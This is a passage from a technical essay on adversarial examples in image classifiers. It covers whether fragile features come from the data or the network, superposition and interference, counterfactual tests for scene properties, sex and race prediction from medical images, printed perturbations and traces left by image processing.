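Crawford and colleagues tried to sort individual perturbations. For each attacked network, they trained four more copies from different random starting weights, then averaged the copies' outputs for the original picture and for the perturbed one. They measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two averages, which is zero when they are identical. To get a score, they divided this distance by the average distance between ordinary pictures of the original class and the class the attack produced. If an attack makes the network label a frog a truck, a score of 1 means the copies' outputs changed as much as they normally differ between a real frog and a real truck. A score near 0 means the copies' outputs hardly changed, which marks the perturbation as an adversarial bug.

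The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.10. The third column is for networks trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose error stays low when the weights change slightly.

| Limit in brightness steps | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% | 27.8% | |
| 3 | 39.6% | 16.2% | |
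| 5 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16 | | | 24.5% |
| 32 | | | 3.5% |

For an ordinary network at the usual limit of 8 steps, nearly every successful attack also affected the copies. Bugs were common only when the limit was very small, apparently because a tiny change can reach an irregular spot in one network but cannot move a predictive feature far enough. On a dataset of photographed house numbers, bugs made up 34.7% of successful attacks at 3 steps and 10.3% at 8. The proportions depend on the cut-off. With a limit of 1 step on CIFAR-10, 64.3% of successful attacks scored below 0.10 and 23.1% scored below 0.01. Crawford and colleagues think the two kinds probably lie on a continuous spectrum.

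Two other results suggest that the score tracks a real difference. First, when the researchers flipped, cropped, slightly rotated or recoloured the perturbed pictures, ordinary perturbations still produced the attacker's label 95.1% of the time. Perturbations built not to transfer did so only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% of those pictures went back to their original label. Second, the sharpness-aware networks had far fewer bugs, but changing the features that the copies shared still took an average perturbation with a total size of 0.38, the same as for ordinary networks. Adversarial training raised that size to 1.61. Because sharpness-aware training reduced the bugs but left the shared features as fragile as before, the bugs and the shared features probably have different causes.

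All this assumes that whatever several copies share belongs to the data. The assumption can fail in both directions. A real regularity that only one training run picked up would count as a bug, while a quirk that every copy develops because they share a design, training pictures and training method would count as a feature of the data. Crawford and colleagues defend the assumption with earlier findings that networks with different starting weights learn to divide the space of images in similar ways, though they admit that it may not hold for every design. But they also write that the task doesn't uniquely determine the features, which depend on how a network processes its input. So the score separates shared responses from idiosyncratic ones, but it doesn't establish whether the shared ones originate in the photographs.

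### Features that suit one kind of training

Li and colleagues' comparison of training methods also bears on where the features come from. They used the filtering procedure described earlier to extract features from networks trained with labels. For the non-robust set, they limited the total change to 0.5 so that each picture still looked like the original. They then trained new networks on the resulting pictures, either with labels or with one of three label-free methods, which were matching altered versions of the same picture (contrastive), filling in hidden parts (masked) and removing noise (diffusion). For the label-free methods, they fitted a simple linear classifier to what the network had learned, using the altered pictures and their new labels, and tested it on ordinary pictures.

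Some of these methods are less accurate than others even with normal photographs, so Li and colleagues divided each method's accuracy by its accuracy with unaltered training pictures. A score of 1 means no loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the contrastive network scored 0.791 with robust features and 0.433 with non-robust ones. The lowest score across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, non-robust features scored 0.645 with labeled training but only 0.141 with diffusion, where robust features scored 0.861.

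The conclusion that non-robust features are "not real features" depends on the premise that a real feature must help under every kind of training. Li and colleagues support this premise with the example of a backdoor, a meaningless mark that an attacker adds to the training pictures of one class so that a network learns to associate the mark with that class. They are right that a pattern can predict a label without being meaningful. But the mark is in the image files, and a network that responds to it has learned a true correlation in its training set. The example therefore supports the view that non-robust features come more from how someone put the dataset together than from the network.

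The design of the test may also put non-robust features at a disadvantage. A truck picture relabelled "frog" still looks like a truck, and its frog pattern is a change of only a few brightness steps. A network trained with labels has to learn this faint pattern, because the visible truck doesn't help it predict the label. A network that fills in hidden patches gets no labels during its main training, and the visible truck helps it far more than the faint pattern does. It could ignore the pattern even if the pattern were common in real photographs of frogs. The robust pictures don't create this conflict, because their visible content matches the new label.

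Another possible objection is that features taken from networks trained with labels will naturally suit networks trained the same way. Li and colleagues checked this by extracting non-robust features from the other three kinds of network. In one version they started from random noise, so the images contained no original object, such as a truck, to compete with the extracted features. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%.

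| Features taken from | Trained with labels | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive network | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Masked network | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Diffusion network | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

So the procedure does not specially favor labels. Each set of features worked best for the kind of network that supplied it, although for the masked network the advantage over contrastive learning was negligible. This answers the narrow objection but makes the larger conclusion harder to draw, because two different explanations would produce much the same table. The four methods might pick up different faint regularities from the same photographs, since their training objectives differ, or the extraction might mostly record quirks of each network.

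The transfer results are more informative about the cause. Li and colleagues found that perturbations transferred well among three different network designs trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when both networks were ResNets. The network's design therefore probably doesn't explain what the networks trained with labels share. The remaining explanation is the pictures together with the task of labelling them. However, some of the poor transfer between methods came from the details of the attack. Perturbations aimed at the contrastive objective lowered classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, but accuracy fell to 33.2% when the researchers used a simpler objective, which just moves the network's representation of the perturbed picture away from that of the original.

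### Superposition

Another explanation for why networks are fragile is that they store more features than they have dimensions. Each layer of a network holds a fixed-length list of numbers, and its number of dimensions is the length of that list. A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions if each feature is a direction, meaning a particular combination of the numbers, instead of a single number. Researchers call this superposition. Because there are more features than dimensions, the directions cannot all be at right angles, so each feature partly registers as others.

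Suppose a layer holds two numbers but has to store three amounts: the evidence for a cat, a dog and a truck. It uses the direction (1, 0) for cat, (0, 1) for dog and (−0.71, 0.71) for truck. To store a picture, the network multiplies each direction by the amount of evidence and adds the results. To read an amount back, it multiplies the stored numbers by the matching numbers of that direction and adds. If a_j is the true amount of feature j, v_j its direction and h the stored list, the readout is

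v_j·h = a_j + Σ a_i (v_j·v_i)

where the sum runs over all the other features i. The sum is the interference, and it would vanish if the directions were all at right angles.

A picture with one unit of cat evidence and nothing else gives the stored list (1, 0). The readouts are 1 for cat, 0 for dog and −0.71 for truck, so the network answers "cat". Now an attacker adds 0.8 of truck evidence:

| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
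|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence in the picture | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Network's readout | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.09 |

The network outputs "dog" although the picture contains no evidence of a dog and cat is still the best-supported class. Normal photographs seldom cause this error because few features are strongly present at once, and cats rarely appear with trucks. The attacker's 0.8 is not small, but a real layer stores many more features. If a hundred of them each overlap with "dog" by 0.1, changing each by 0.1 in the right direction raises the dog readout by 1.

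Which attack works depends on how the network arranges its directions. If the truck direction were (0.71, 0.71), the extra truck evidence would raise cat and dog equally, and the answer would still be "cat". Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) use a similar pair of examples in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* to show that the number of dimensions alone does not determine which perturbations succeed.

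### Experiments on interference

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, first trained small artificial networks to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. Networks use more superposition when features rarely occur together, so the researchers could increase it by making the features rarer. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip when the networks stored features in opposite pairs. Conversely, adversarial training made the networks less vulnerable and lowered the number of features they stored per dimension.

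No one can directly observe the true features of a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis used an indirect measure for ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet. They trained sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that approximately reconstruct a layer's activations from a few directions chosen from a large set. The autoencoders made smaller errors on adversarially trained networks, as one would expect if those networks had less superposition. Attacked images also activated more of the directions. In the last stage, an average of 126 were active for clean images and 351 for images under an iterative attack, though a one-step attack hardly changed the number.

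Gorton and Lewis could think of no explanation for the smaller errors other than reduced superposition. But superposition could also fall as a side effect of adversarial training, if the network drops faint predictive patterns and so has fewer features to store. The network would then show less superposition and less vulnerability, even if the vulnerability had come entirely from those patterns. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to change the superposition in a real classifier directly, which Gorton and Lewis acknowledge they had no way to do.

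Stevinson and colleagues used an artificial task that supplies several numbers as evidence for each class, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. They can recompute the totals after any perturbation, so they know whether the correct answer has changed. From the arrangement of directions in the network's layer, they derived which perturbation should work best. Real attacks matched it closely, with a similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random perturbations score 0. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, all of the thousand attempted attacks failed.

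Stevinson and colleagues explain transfer by which features tend to occur together. Features that are often active at the same time would often interfere, so training pushes their directions apart. The more such relations the data contain, the fewer arrangements of directions are possible, and separately trained networks end up with the same one, perhaps rotated. A rotation doesn't change the overlaps between directions, so the same perturbation works on both networks. The researchers tested this on 45 pairs of networks for each of three kinds of artificial data. Attacks transferred 5% of the time when the inputs were independent, 33% when they came in linked pairs, and 98% when all the classes were related in a fixed circular order.

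They also trained vision transformers on photographs, with a narrow layer inserted before the final answer. An attack meant to turn a truck into a car also shifted the scores of other classes, such as horse and ship, and the overlaps between directions predicted these side effects. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was 0.89 when ten classes shared two dimensions, but only 0.16 with ten dimensions, where attacks still succeeded. In a network without a narrow layer, a stronger penalty on large weights cut the effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. Interference in the last layer therefore explains a lot about compressed networks but little about networks with more dimensions available. It may matter more in earlier layers, which have far more than ten features to store. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability,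 not that it is necessary.

### Whether interference and data features exclude each other

Fragility can come from the evidence or from how a network stores it, and the same network may well have both problems. Measurement B is fragile however a network stores it. Its class averages are only 0.04 apart, so a shift of that size can fool any network that relies on it. The cat evidence in the example is not itself fragile. A network with three dimensions could store all three amounts separately, and an attacker would then have to add more dog or truck evidence than there is cat evidence.

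The 2019 formulas don't distinguish these sources of fragility. The dog readout is a function from an image to a number. If it matches the label on average in ordinary photographs and a small perturbation reverses it, it counts as a useful non-robust feature, even when all the evidence it uses is robust. It is similar to the twin that Nakkiran described, but more realistic.

Transfer between networks can't show whether a feature lies in the data or in the trained network either, which I think is the most important consequence of the superposition experiments. In the artificial task, the only clue to the label is the total evidence for each class, and a network with enough capacity uses it robustly. Yet 98% of attacks transferred between networks with too little capacity. These attacks would presumably score high on Crawford and colleagues' measure, and so would count as using features of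 the data. That description is partly right, because relations among the inputs determine which directions interfere, but the inputs contain no faint clue for the networks to discover.

The relabelling experiments are harder to explain by interference alone. If a perturbation makes a network classify a cat as a dog by adding truck evidence, a second network trained on the result should learn to associate truck evidence with dogs, which doesn't help it classify ordinary pictures. Gorton and Lewis suggest that perturbations contain interfering combinations of features the network uses. That might explain the results if the second network arranges its feature directions as the first did. It plausibly would, since the relabelled pictures keep nearly all their visible content, and so most of the relations that shape the arrangement. Researchers could test this on the artificial task by relabelling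 perturbed inputs with fixed targets and checking whether a new network learns the true rule. If it does, a good score in the relabelling experiment is not enough to establish that the data contain faint regularities; otherwise, interference is a poor explanation of the 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Simple classifiers give some evidence that not all the fragility comes from how networks store features. Goh found useful non-robust features among weighted sums of pixel values, and Engstrom and colleagues took this as further confirmation that such features exist in real datasets. A weighted sum of pixels has no hidden layer in which stored features could interfere with each other, so superposition cannot explain why these features are fragile.

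Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, argue for a position between the two. Their evidence suggests that the non-robust features of ordinary networks respond to small patterns that normally come as part of larger, recognisable ones, rather than to separate statistical quirks of the dataset. A network might respond to the fine edge of an ear as well as to the ear itself. The edge would then be a real part of the picture, and the network's error would be responding to it even when the ear is missing.

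Widening a network's layers while keeping its pictures and accuracy the same would help show how much of its vulnerability comes from interference and how much from patterns like B. If interference is mainly responsible, vulnerability should fall as the directions move apart. If the network depends on patterns like B, extra room should make little difference. Stevinson and colleagues note that larger networks tend to be only slightly more robust, which seems to count against interference as the main cause, but a larger network may use the extra room to store more features and end up just as crowded. The test therefore needs to measure crowding as well as size. A complementary test would use perturbations computed without any network, by measuring how the fine detail of frog and truck pictures differs on average and adding that difference to new pictures. If these changes fooled networks as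 easily as ordinary attacks of the same size, the weakness would have to involve a regularity in the files, whatever its origin.

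## When an image feature counts as a property of the scene

Suppose two people photograph the same cat at the same moment with different cameras. The files differ in almost every pixel, but they show the same scene. A feature with the same value in both files may well measure something about the cat, while one whose value differs a lot must depend at least partly on the cameras. Such comparisons are counterfactual, because they concern what a feature's value would be if one thing changed and everything else stayed the same. They can distinguish sources of a feature's value that the 2019 formulas and a held-out test set do not.

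### Three tests

A labelled picture depends on a scene, an imaging chain and a collection, and each can vary while the other two stay fixed.

In the scene test, a photographer takes pictures of cats, then photographs dogs in the same place under the same light, with the same camera and processing. If the feature's average value differs between the two sets, the difference comes from the animals. If it doesn't, the feature picks up no difference between cats and dogs that the camera and processing can record.

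The chain test changes the camera or the processing while keeping the animal the same. If the feature's value changes, the feature depends on the chain. Otherwise, it is independent of the chain, at least over the range of equipment and settings tried.

In the collection test, researchers keep the same kinds of animals and the same cameras but choose the pictures differently, for example by taking equal numbers of cats and dogs from each website. The feature's value for any given picture stays the same because the file is unchanged, but how well the feature predicts the label may change. If the feature stops predicting the label, it did so before only because of how people had chosen the pictures.

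If every cat picture in the original collection comes from one website and every dog picture from another, two of the four combinations of animal and site are missing. The table gives the average of measurement B for all four.

| What B measures | Cat, site 1 | Dog, site 1 | Cat, site 2 | Dog, site 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Compression | 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
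| Fur, which site 2 smooths away | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0 | 0 |

The original collection contains only cats from site 1 and dogs from site 2, and the fur and compression rows are identical for those pictures. The scene test distinguishes fur from compression by comparing cats and dogs from the same site. The collection test also distinguishes them, because in a balanced collection B would predict the label only if it measured fur.

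The tests give conflicting results for the last row. B passes the scene test at site 1 and fails it at site 2. It also fails the chain test, since the same cat gets a different value at each site. In a balanced collection it would be right for about 74% of pictures. B is best understood as measuring a property of the animals that one of the two chains doesn't record. A chain's failure to record a property is no reason to think the property belongs to the chain.

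The scene test matters most for deciding where a pattern comes from. If changing some property of the scene changes the feature under at least one fixed chain, the feature carries information about that property. The chain test shows how far the measurement depends on the equipment, and the collection test shows how far the feature's usefulness depends on which pictures people chose. A feature can also respond to both fur and compression, in which case the answer is a proportion rather than a yes or no.

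### Fur, noise and a faulty lens

Fur too fine for people to see is the easiest of the hard cases, because none of the tests depends on human eyesight. If cat hair differs from dog hair and a camera records the difference, the difference is a property of the animals, just as bacteria were in pond water before anyone had a microscope. The limit is the image's resolution. In a 32-by-32-pixel image, one pixel may cover a centimetre or two of the cat, so the image can't record individual hairs, but it can still record their average effect, such as how much light the coat scatters.

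Regular structures too fine for the pixels to resolve can also leave a pattern that looks nothing like them. Suppose the barbs of a feather are evenly spaced, 1.1 pixels apart, and the camera samples one point per pixel. Each sample falls at a slightly different place relative to the nearest barb, so broad bands appear in the file, 11 pixels apart. If the pixels were a tenth larger, the samples would have the same spacing as the barbs and the bands would disappear. The bird has no such bands, but they depend on the feather as well as the sensor, and for someone who knows the camera they are good evidence of how the barbs are spaced. A feature that passes the scene test therefore carries information about the scene, but the pattern in the file may not resemble anything there.

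Noise is harder, because a feature that measures it can fall or rise in the scene test depending on what "the same imaging chain" means. Light reaches a sensor as separate photons, and their number varies at random by about the square root of the average. In good light, a pixel might catch 100 photons, give or take 10. With a quarter of the light, it catches 25, give or take 5. If the camera's settings are locked, the picture gets darker and the noise in the file halves. If the camera compensates by multiplying everything by four, the brightness returns to 100 and the noise rises to 20.

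Most people use automatic camera settings, so for ordinary photographs it makes more sense to fix the rule that determines the settings than to fix the settings themselves. Under that rule, you can infer from the noise in a picture of a badger at night how dark the scene was, but nothing more about the badger, because a picture of a cat in the same darkness would have the same noise.

Many lenses focus red and blue light in slightly different places, and the error grows towards the corners of the frame. A small piece cut from a photograph may therefore have coloured fringes that show where in the frame it came from. Moving an object from the centre to the corner widens its fringes, so the fringes pass the scene test if the object's position relative to the camera counts as part of the scene. Replacing the object with another that has similar edges doesn't change the fringes, and a better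 lens removes them. If photographers tend to centre their pets but catch wild birds near the edge, the fringes will help to tell pets from birds, but only in pictures framed that way.

### Intrinsic and relational properties

The thickness of a cat's hair is an intrinsic property, which the cat has regardless of its surroundings. The cat's distance from the camera is a relational property, because it also depends on where the camera is. Relational properties can be real too. For example, an object's weight depends on which planet it is on, and whether a berry is poisonous depends on who eats it.

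Suppose people usually photograph lions from far away. Their pictures will tend to have more haze and flatter perspective, so a feature that responds to these will help to identify lions. In a scene test, the feature would change if the lion were brought closer, but not if a large dog took its place. The feature therefore measures distance from the camera, which is a fact about each scene. It doesn't measure the tendency to photograph lions from afar, which is a fact about many photographs and the people who took them rather than any single scene. That tendency explains why distance predicts the label "lion".

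A workable definition of the scene includes whatever determines the light arriving at the lens, such as distance, direction and illumination, and excludes what the equipment does afterwards. Without such a limit, someone might object that if the camera's position counts as part of the scene, its lens and compression settings should too. The definition is partly a convention, and a researcher who prefers a narrower one can still use the tests, provided it is clear which facts stay fixed.

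Relational properties also make the collection test harder to interpret. People keep their distance from lions because lions are dangerous, so distance would still predict "lion" in many new collections, though not in pictures from zoos. A correlation can therefore hold across new photographers, cameras and websites even though the feature measures nothing about the animal itself.

### Sex from photographs of the retina

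In medical imaging, networks have found information that experts could not see, and researchers have tried to trace it. In 2018, Poplin and colleagues reported that a network could tell men from women in colour photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.97, meaning that it would give a randomly chosen man's picture a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman's 97% of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Ophthalmologists knew of no visible difference that would explain the result. In 2020, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues pointed out in a letter, *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, that it had not yet been replicated.

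Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, came close to it with an AUC of 0.93. They trained a network on 173,819 photographs from the UK Biobank, a large health study, and it was right for 86.5% of test pictures. Accuracy fell to 78.6% on 252 photographs from a London eye hospital, which had used a different camera model and whose patients had far more eye disease. Nearly all of the fall came from patients with disease at the fovea, the centre of sharpest vision. The network was right for 69.4% of these patients and 85.4% of the others.

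The hospital pictures came from different people, a different camera and a different collection. Since accuracy hardly dropped for eyes with a healthy fovea, a quirk of one camera or one set of pictures can't explain most of the result, although the same company made both cameras. The drop for diseased eyes also suggests that the network uses the tissue around the fovea.

Poplin and colleagues made heat maps of the areas that most affected their network's answer. For sex, these highlighted the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, in 78% of a sample of pictures and the blood vessels in 71%. A heat map shows which areas affected a network's answer but not what in those areas mattered. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, therefore used such maps only as a source of hypotheses. They trained their own network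 and used its maps to propose 14 specific differences between men's and women's retinas. They measured these in 100 new photographs and found nine to be significant, then measured the nine in another 400, which confirmed five. In the men's pictures, the blood vessels were longer, had more branches and more junctions, and covered more of the upper outer part of the retina, and the area around the optic disc was darker.

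Before training, 26 ophthalmologists did no better than chance at telling the sexes apart in the pictures. They did much better after a short lesson on the confirmed differences, so at least some of what distinguishes the pictures is visible to people who know what to look for.

This is the most successful attempt at tracing the information, but its own network had an AUC of only 0.73, so the five differences may be a small part of what the 0.97 network used. Finding a difference between men's and women's eyes also doesn't prove that a network relies on it. A more direct check would be to alter the vessels in a picture and see whether the network's prediction changes.

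The patient's eye is part of both the scene and the imaging chain, because light passes through the patient's own cornea and lens on its way to the camera. A camera with a fixed angle of view takes in more of the retina in a longer eye, and men's eyes are longer on average. The longer vessels in men's pictures might therefore partly reflect eye size, which is a fact about anatomy but not about the vessels. However, *Effects of age, sex, and axial length on macular structure and perfusion* reports that women's retinas are thinner around the centre even after adjusting for eye length, though it is unclear how much of this difference a colour photograph could reveal.

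The closest thing to a scene test is *The German National Cohort* (Roa, Beuse and colleagues, 2026), which used photographs from 18 study centres that all had the same camera model and followed the same procedure. The centres had invited people picked at random from population registers. Seven kinds of network, trained on good-quality pictures from a pool of 153,134 pictures of 45,247 people, predicted sex with an AUC between 0.90 and 0.92. Because the equipment and procedure were the same for everyone, the networks are unlikely to have merely learned to predict sex from differences between cameras.

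This still doesn't show that the difference is intrinsic to male and female eyes. The men had slightly higher blood pressure and were more likely to have smoked in the past, and both can affect the retina. The obvious measurements didn't explain the networks' success either. Roa and colleagues found that sex differences in the optic disc and blood vessels were statistically significant but small. Vessel density was slightly higher in women, whereas Delavari and colleagues had found more vessel coverage in men. These results may not contradict each other, because the two groups measured different parts of the retina and Roa and colleagues had no data on eye length to correct for magnification.

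Small differences can add up. In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, Yamashita and colleagues combined several measurements of colour, vessel angles and the shape of the optic disc, and reached an accuracy of 77.9%. This is well above chance but below that of the best networks. Delavari and colleagues criticised the analysis for testing about 40 measurements on the same pictures without correcting for the number of tests.

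Matching the men and women more closely has not settled which features matter either. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025), Delavari's group compared men and women with diabetic eye disease, matched for age, ethnicity, blood sugar and disease severity. Two networks distinguished the sexes with AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75. The heat maps highlighted the centre of the retina in women and the optic disc and outer vessels in men, but the researchers could not identify which features in those areas mattered. So there is much better evidence that these networks use something about the eye than about what they use.

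### Recorded race from chest X-rays

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. They treat race as a social category rather than a biological one. Race in this sense can't be an intrinsic property of a chest, so a network can predict it from an X-ray only through something correlated with it, such as differences in patients' bodies, health or living conditions, or in how staff took the image.

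The networks predicted patients' race from chest X-rays in three large collections, and still did so when tested on a collection they hadn't trained on. In those tests the AUC ranged from 0.91 to 0.98, depending on the collection and the racial group. Radiologists generally believe they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. To check some simple explanations, the researchers also tried to predict race without the images.

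| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.94–0.99 |
| Body-mass index | 0.52–0.55 |
| Disease labels | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |

None of these predicts nearly as well as the X-ray. The result is less clear-cut for a network trained on a set in which diseases were equally common across the groups. Its AUC was 0.75, possibly because the balanced set was smaller or because disease contributes more than the labels alone suggest.

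The researchers also could not trace the networks' ability to any region, frequency range or body part. The networks did well on X-rays filtered to keep only fine detail, even when radiologists could no longer tell that the pictures were X-rays. They did better than chance on images shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels. In most cases, they did almost as well with a ninth of the image as with the whole.

Two of their experiments resemble the tests above. Networks still did well when all the images came from the same type of equipment or from one hospital, so differences between machines aren't the main explanation. But staff using the same machine can position patients differently or choose different settings, and the experiment doesn't control for that. In a form of chain test, the researchers also tried a network on X-rays that someone had digitised a second time. Its accuracy dropped but stayed above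 chance, so part of the signal survived.

Gichoya and colleagues took the good results across hospitals as evidence that local differences in how staff take X-rays don't explain them. That inference is fair, but the results could still come from habits that many hospitals share, which would carry over to new collections just as distance does for lions.

Later work gives more weight to this possibility. *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* (Burns, Zaiman and colleagues, 2023) used 298,827 X-rays to investigate whether information about race lies in the number of pixels at each brightness rather than in the shapes. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) reports that these counts alone were enough to identify race. The counts don't show the shapes of ribs or lungs. They depend partly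 on how much radiation the tissue absorbs and partly on exposure and contrast settings.

In 2024, Lotter studied how acquisition settings affect the recognition of race, and Sutariya and Petersen cite the study as showing that view position is a major contributor. In one common view, the beam enters through the back of a standing patient. In another, it enters from the front, often because the patient is too ill to get out of bed. If one group has more of its X-rays taken in bed, a network could use the view as a clue to race. Staff choose the view, but their choice reflects how ill the patient is, so the view isn't clearly a property of either the scene or the imaging chain.

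*RadDiff* (2026) looks for more clues of this sort by generating verbal descriptions of how two sets of X-rays differ. The paper trained a network on 15,000 X-rays, a third each from White, Asian and Black patients, and compared those from the White and Asian patients. It concluded that the network relied on the context of the picture rather than on anatomy and was more likely to miss disease in Asian patients. Like the heat maps of the retina, the descriptions are a good source of candidates, but a difference between two sets of pictures doesn't prove that the network uses it.

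Sutariya and Petersen changed the images. They used only frontal X-rays, one per patient, and trained a network to diagnose disease. They then froze the network and trained a final layer to predict race from what it had learned. This measures how much information about race a diagnostic network contains, so the AUCs are much lower than for networks trained to predict race from the start.

| Preparation of the images | Race, same collection | Race, other collection | Diagnosis, other collection |
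|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.742 |
| Cropped to a box around the lungs | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.738 |
| Everything beyond the lungs and a margin masked | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.696 |

Cropping made race harder to predict in the other collection but hardly affected diagnosis. Some of the information about race that carries over between collections therefore seems to lie outside the lungs. The shoulders and arms in that area reflect both the patient's build and how the patient was sitting or lying, so the experiment can't separate anatomy from positioning. The effect was modest, and cropping made no real difference within the original collection.

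A proper chain test would X-ray the same people several times with different settings and positions. Doctors have good reason to avoid the extra radiation, but researchers could process the same raw measurements in different ways or compare images that patients needed anyway. Until someone does this on a large scale, the most likely explanation is an unknown mix of differences in patients' bodies and in how staff took the images.

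None of these studies of sex and race tested the features under adversarial attack, so none showed that they are non-robust in the formal sense. The closest tests, in the race study, gave AUCs of 0.74 to 0.80 on noisy images and 0.64 to 0.72 on blurred ones, but random damage is much milder than an attack. Some of the features may well be robust, such as the length of the blood vessels, which is a large-scale measurement that doctors can learn to see. The studies show that a network can use real differences between photographed bodies that experts have missed. This makes it more plausible that a classifier could use the fine structure of fur, but it isn't evidence that the fragile features in CIFAR-10 reflect real differences like these.

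### Perturbations that survive printing

Some perturbations still fool a network after someone prints the altered picture and photographs the print. At first sight, this suggests that they involve more than a quirk of the image file.

Kurakin and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, printed pairs of clean and perturbed pictures on an office printer and photographed the sheets with a phone, in normal indoor lighting and from roughly straight ahead. They then used a program to crop the pictures from the photographs and ran a classifier on them. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) says that a large share of the perturbations still worked, especially those computed in a single step. But *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) says that the perturbations seemed to work only with small variations in lighting, distance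 and angle.

More recent results show that a perturbation's effect on photographed prints depends heavily on how the attacker computes it. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) describes a similar experiment with six pictures, 113 handheld iPhone photographs, and perturbation limits of 2 to 16 brightness steps per pixel. Printing destroyed the effect of ordinary perturbations, and the network classified the photographs correctly. The researchers then computed new perturbations using the network's outputs for the photographed prints instead of the original files. In many cases, these reduced the network's accuracy on the photographs to zero, but they worked poorly on the original files.

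Some small patterns can still change a network's output after passing through a printer, a lens, a sensor and a second round of processing. Therefore, not every perturbation depends on exact pixel values, and the network can respond to something physically present in front of the camera. With the phone and lighting fixed, swapping the clean print for the perturbed one changes the output, so the pattern passes the scene test.

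But the scene in this test is a sheet of paper, and the pattern is there because the attacker printed it. The result doesn't show that frogs or trucks have this pattern. The block edges left by JPEG compression could also survive being printed and photographed, although they began as a processing artifact. A perturbation that works by making stored features interfere with each other might survive printing too, provided enough of the pattern reaches the network.

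Failure after printing is just as ambiguous, because an office printer, like blurring, destroys real fine detail along with processing traces.

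## Traces of cameras, compression and dataset construction

Each step in producing a dataset image, from the lens to the program that resizes it, changes the pixel values in a regular way that is hard to see but that a network can learn to detect. These changes reflect how a picture was taken and processed, so detecting them helps the network recognise cats only if pictures of cats tend to have been taken or processed differently from the rest.

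### How each step marks the pixels

JPEG compression divides the amount of each frequency in a block of 8 by 8 pixels by a fixed step and stores the nearest whole number. If a block contains 23 units of some fine ripple and the step is 10, the file stores 2, and the ripple comes back as 20 units when someone opens the picture. With a step of 4, the file stores 6 and the ripple comes back as 24. With the step of 10, the amount of this ripple is close to a multiple of 10 in every block, and any ripple under 5 units disappears. A program can therefore work out the compression settings from the amounts that occur. JPEG also treats each block separately, so neighbouring blocks may not quite match where they meet. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) points out that these seams fall in the same places in every image.

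JPEG often stores colour less finely than brightness, because people are worse at seeing fine detail in colour. The 4:4:4 setting keeps a colour value for every pixel, while 4:2:0 keeps one for each two-by-two square. If one pixel in a square is red and the other three are grey, all four are slightly red in the decoded image, although their brightness hardly changes.

Resizing replaces pixels with weighted averages of their neighbours. One simple way to double a picture's width is to insert the average of each neighbouring pair, so that 10 and 20 become 10, 15 and 20. Every second pixel then equals the average of the two beside it, which rarely happens in a picture straight from a camera. Most networks need pictures of one size, often 224 pixels square, so software has to enlarge a picture 100 pixels wide and shrink one 640 pixels wide. The enlarged picture is smoother at the finest scale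 than the shrunken one, so the pixels still carry a trace of each picture's original size.

Sharpening exaggerates the difference between a picture and a blurred copy of it. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, give the formula

sharpened = α·original + (1 − α)·blurred

where α = 1 leaves the picture unchanged. Take a row of pixels that crosses an edge, with values 100, 100, 100, 200, 200, 200. If blurring replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its two neighbours, the blurred row is 100, 100, 133, 167, 200, 200. With α = 2, the sharpened row is 100, 100, 67, 233, 200, 200. The edge now has a dark line on one side and a bright line on the other, and neither was in the scene.

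A lens leaves traces in the picture before any software processes it, such as the coloured fringes described earlier. If the red image is 0.1% larger than the blue one, the two line up at the centre of the frame but are 2 pixels apart at a point 2,000 pixels from the centre. Shrinking the photograph from 4,000 pixels wide to 224 reduces this gap to about a ninth of a pixel. Where the brightness jumps by 100 steps, this shift still changes the red value of one pixel by about 11 steps. Other lens errors blur the corners of the frame or bend straight lines.

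### Traces in trained encoders

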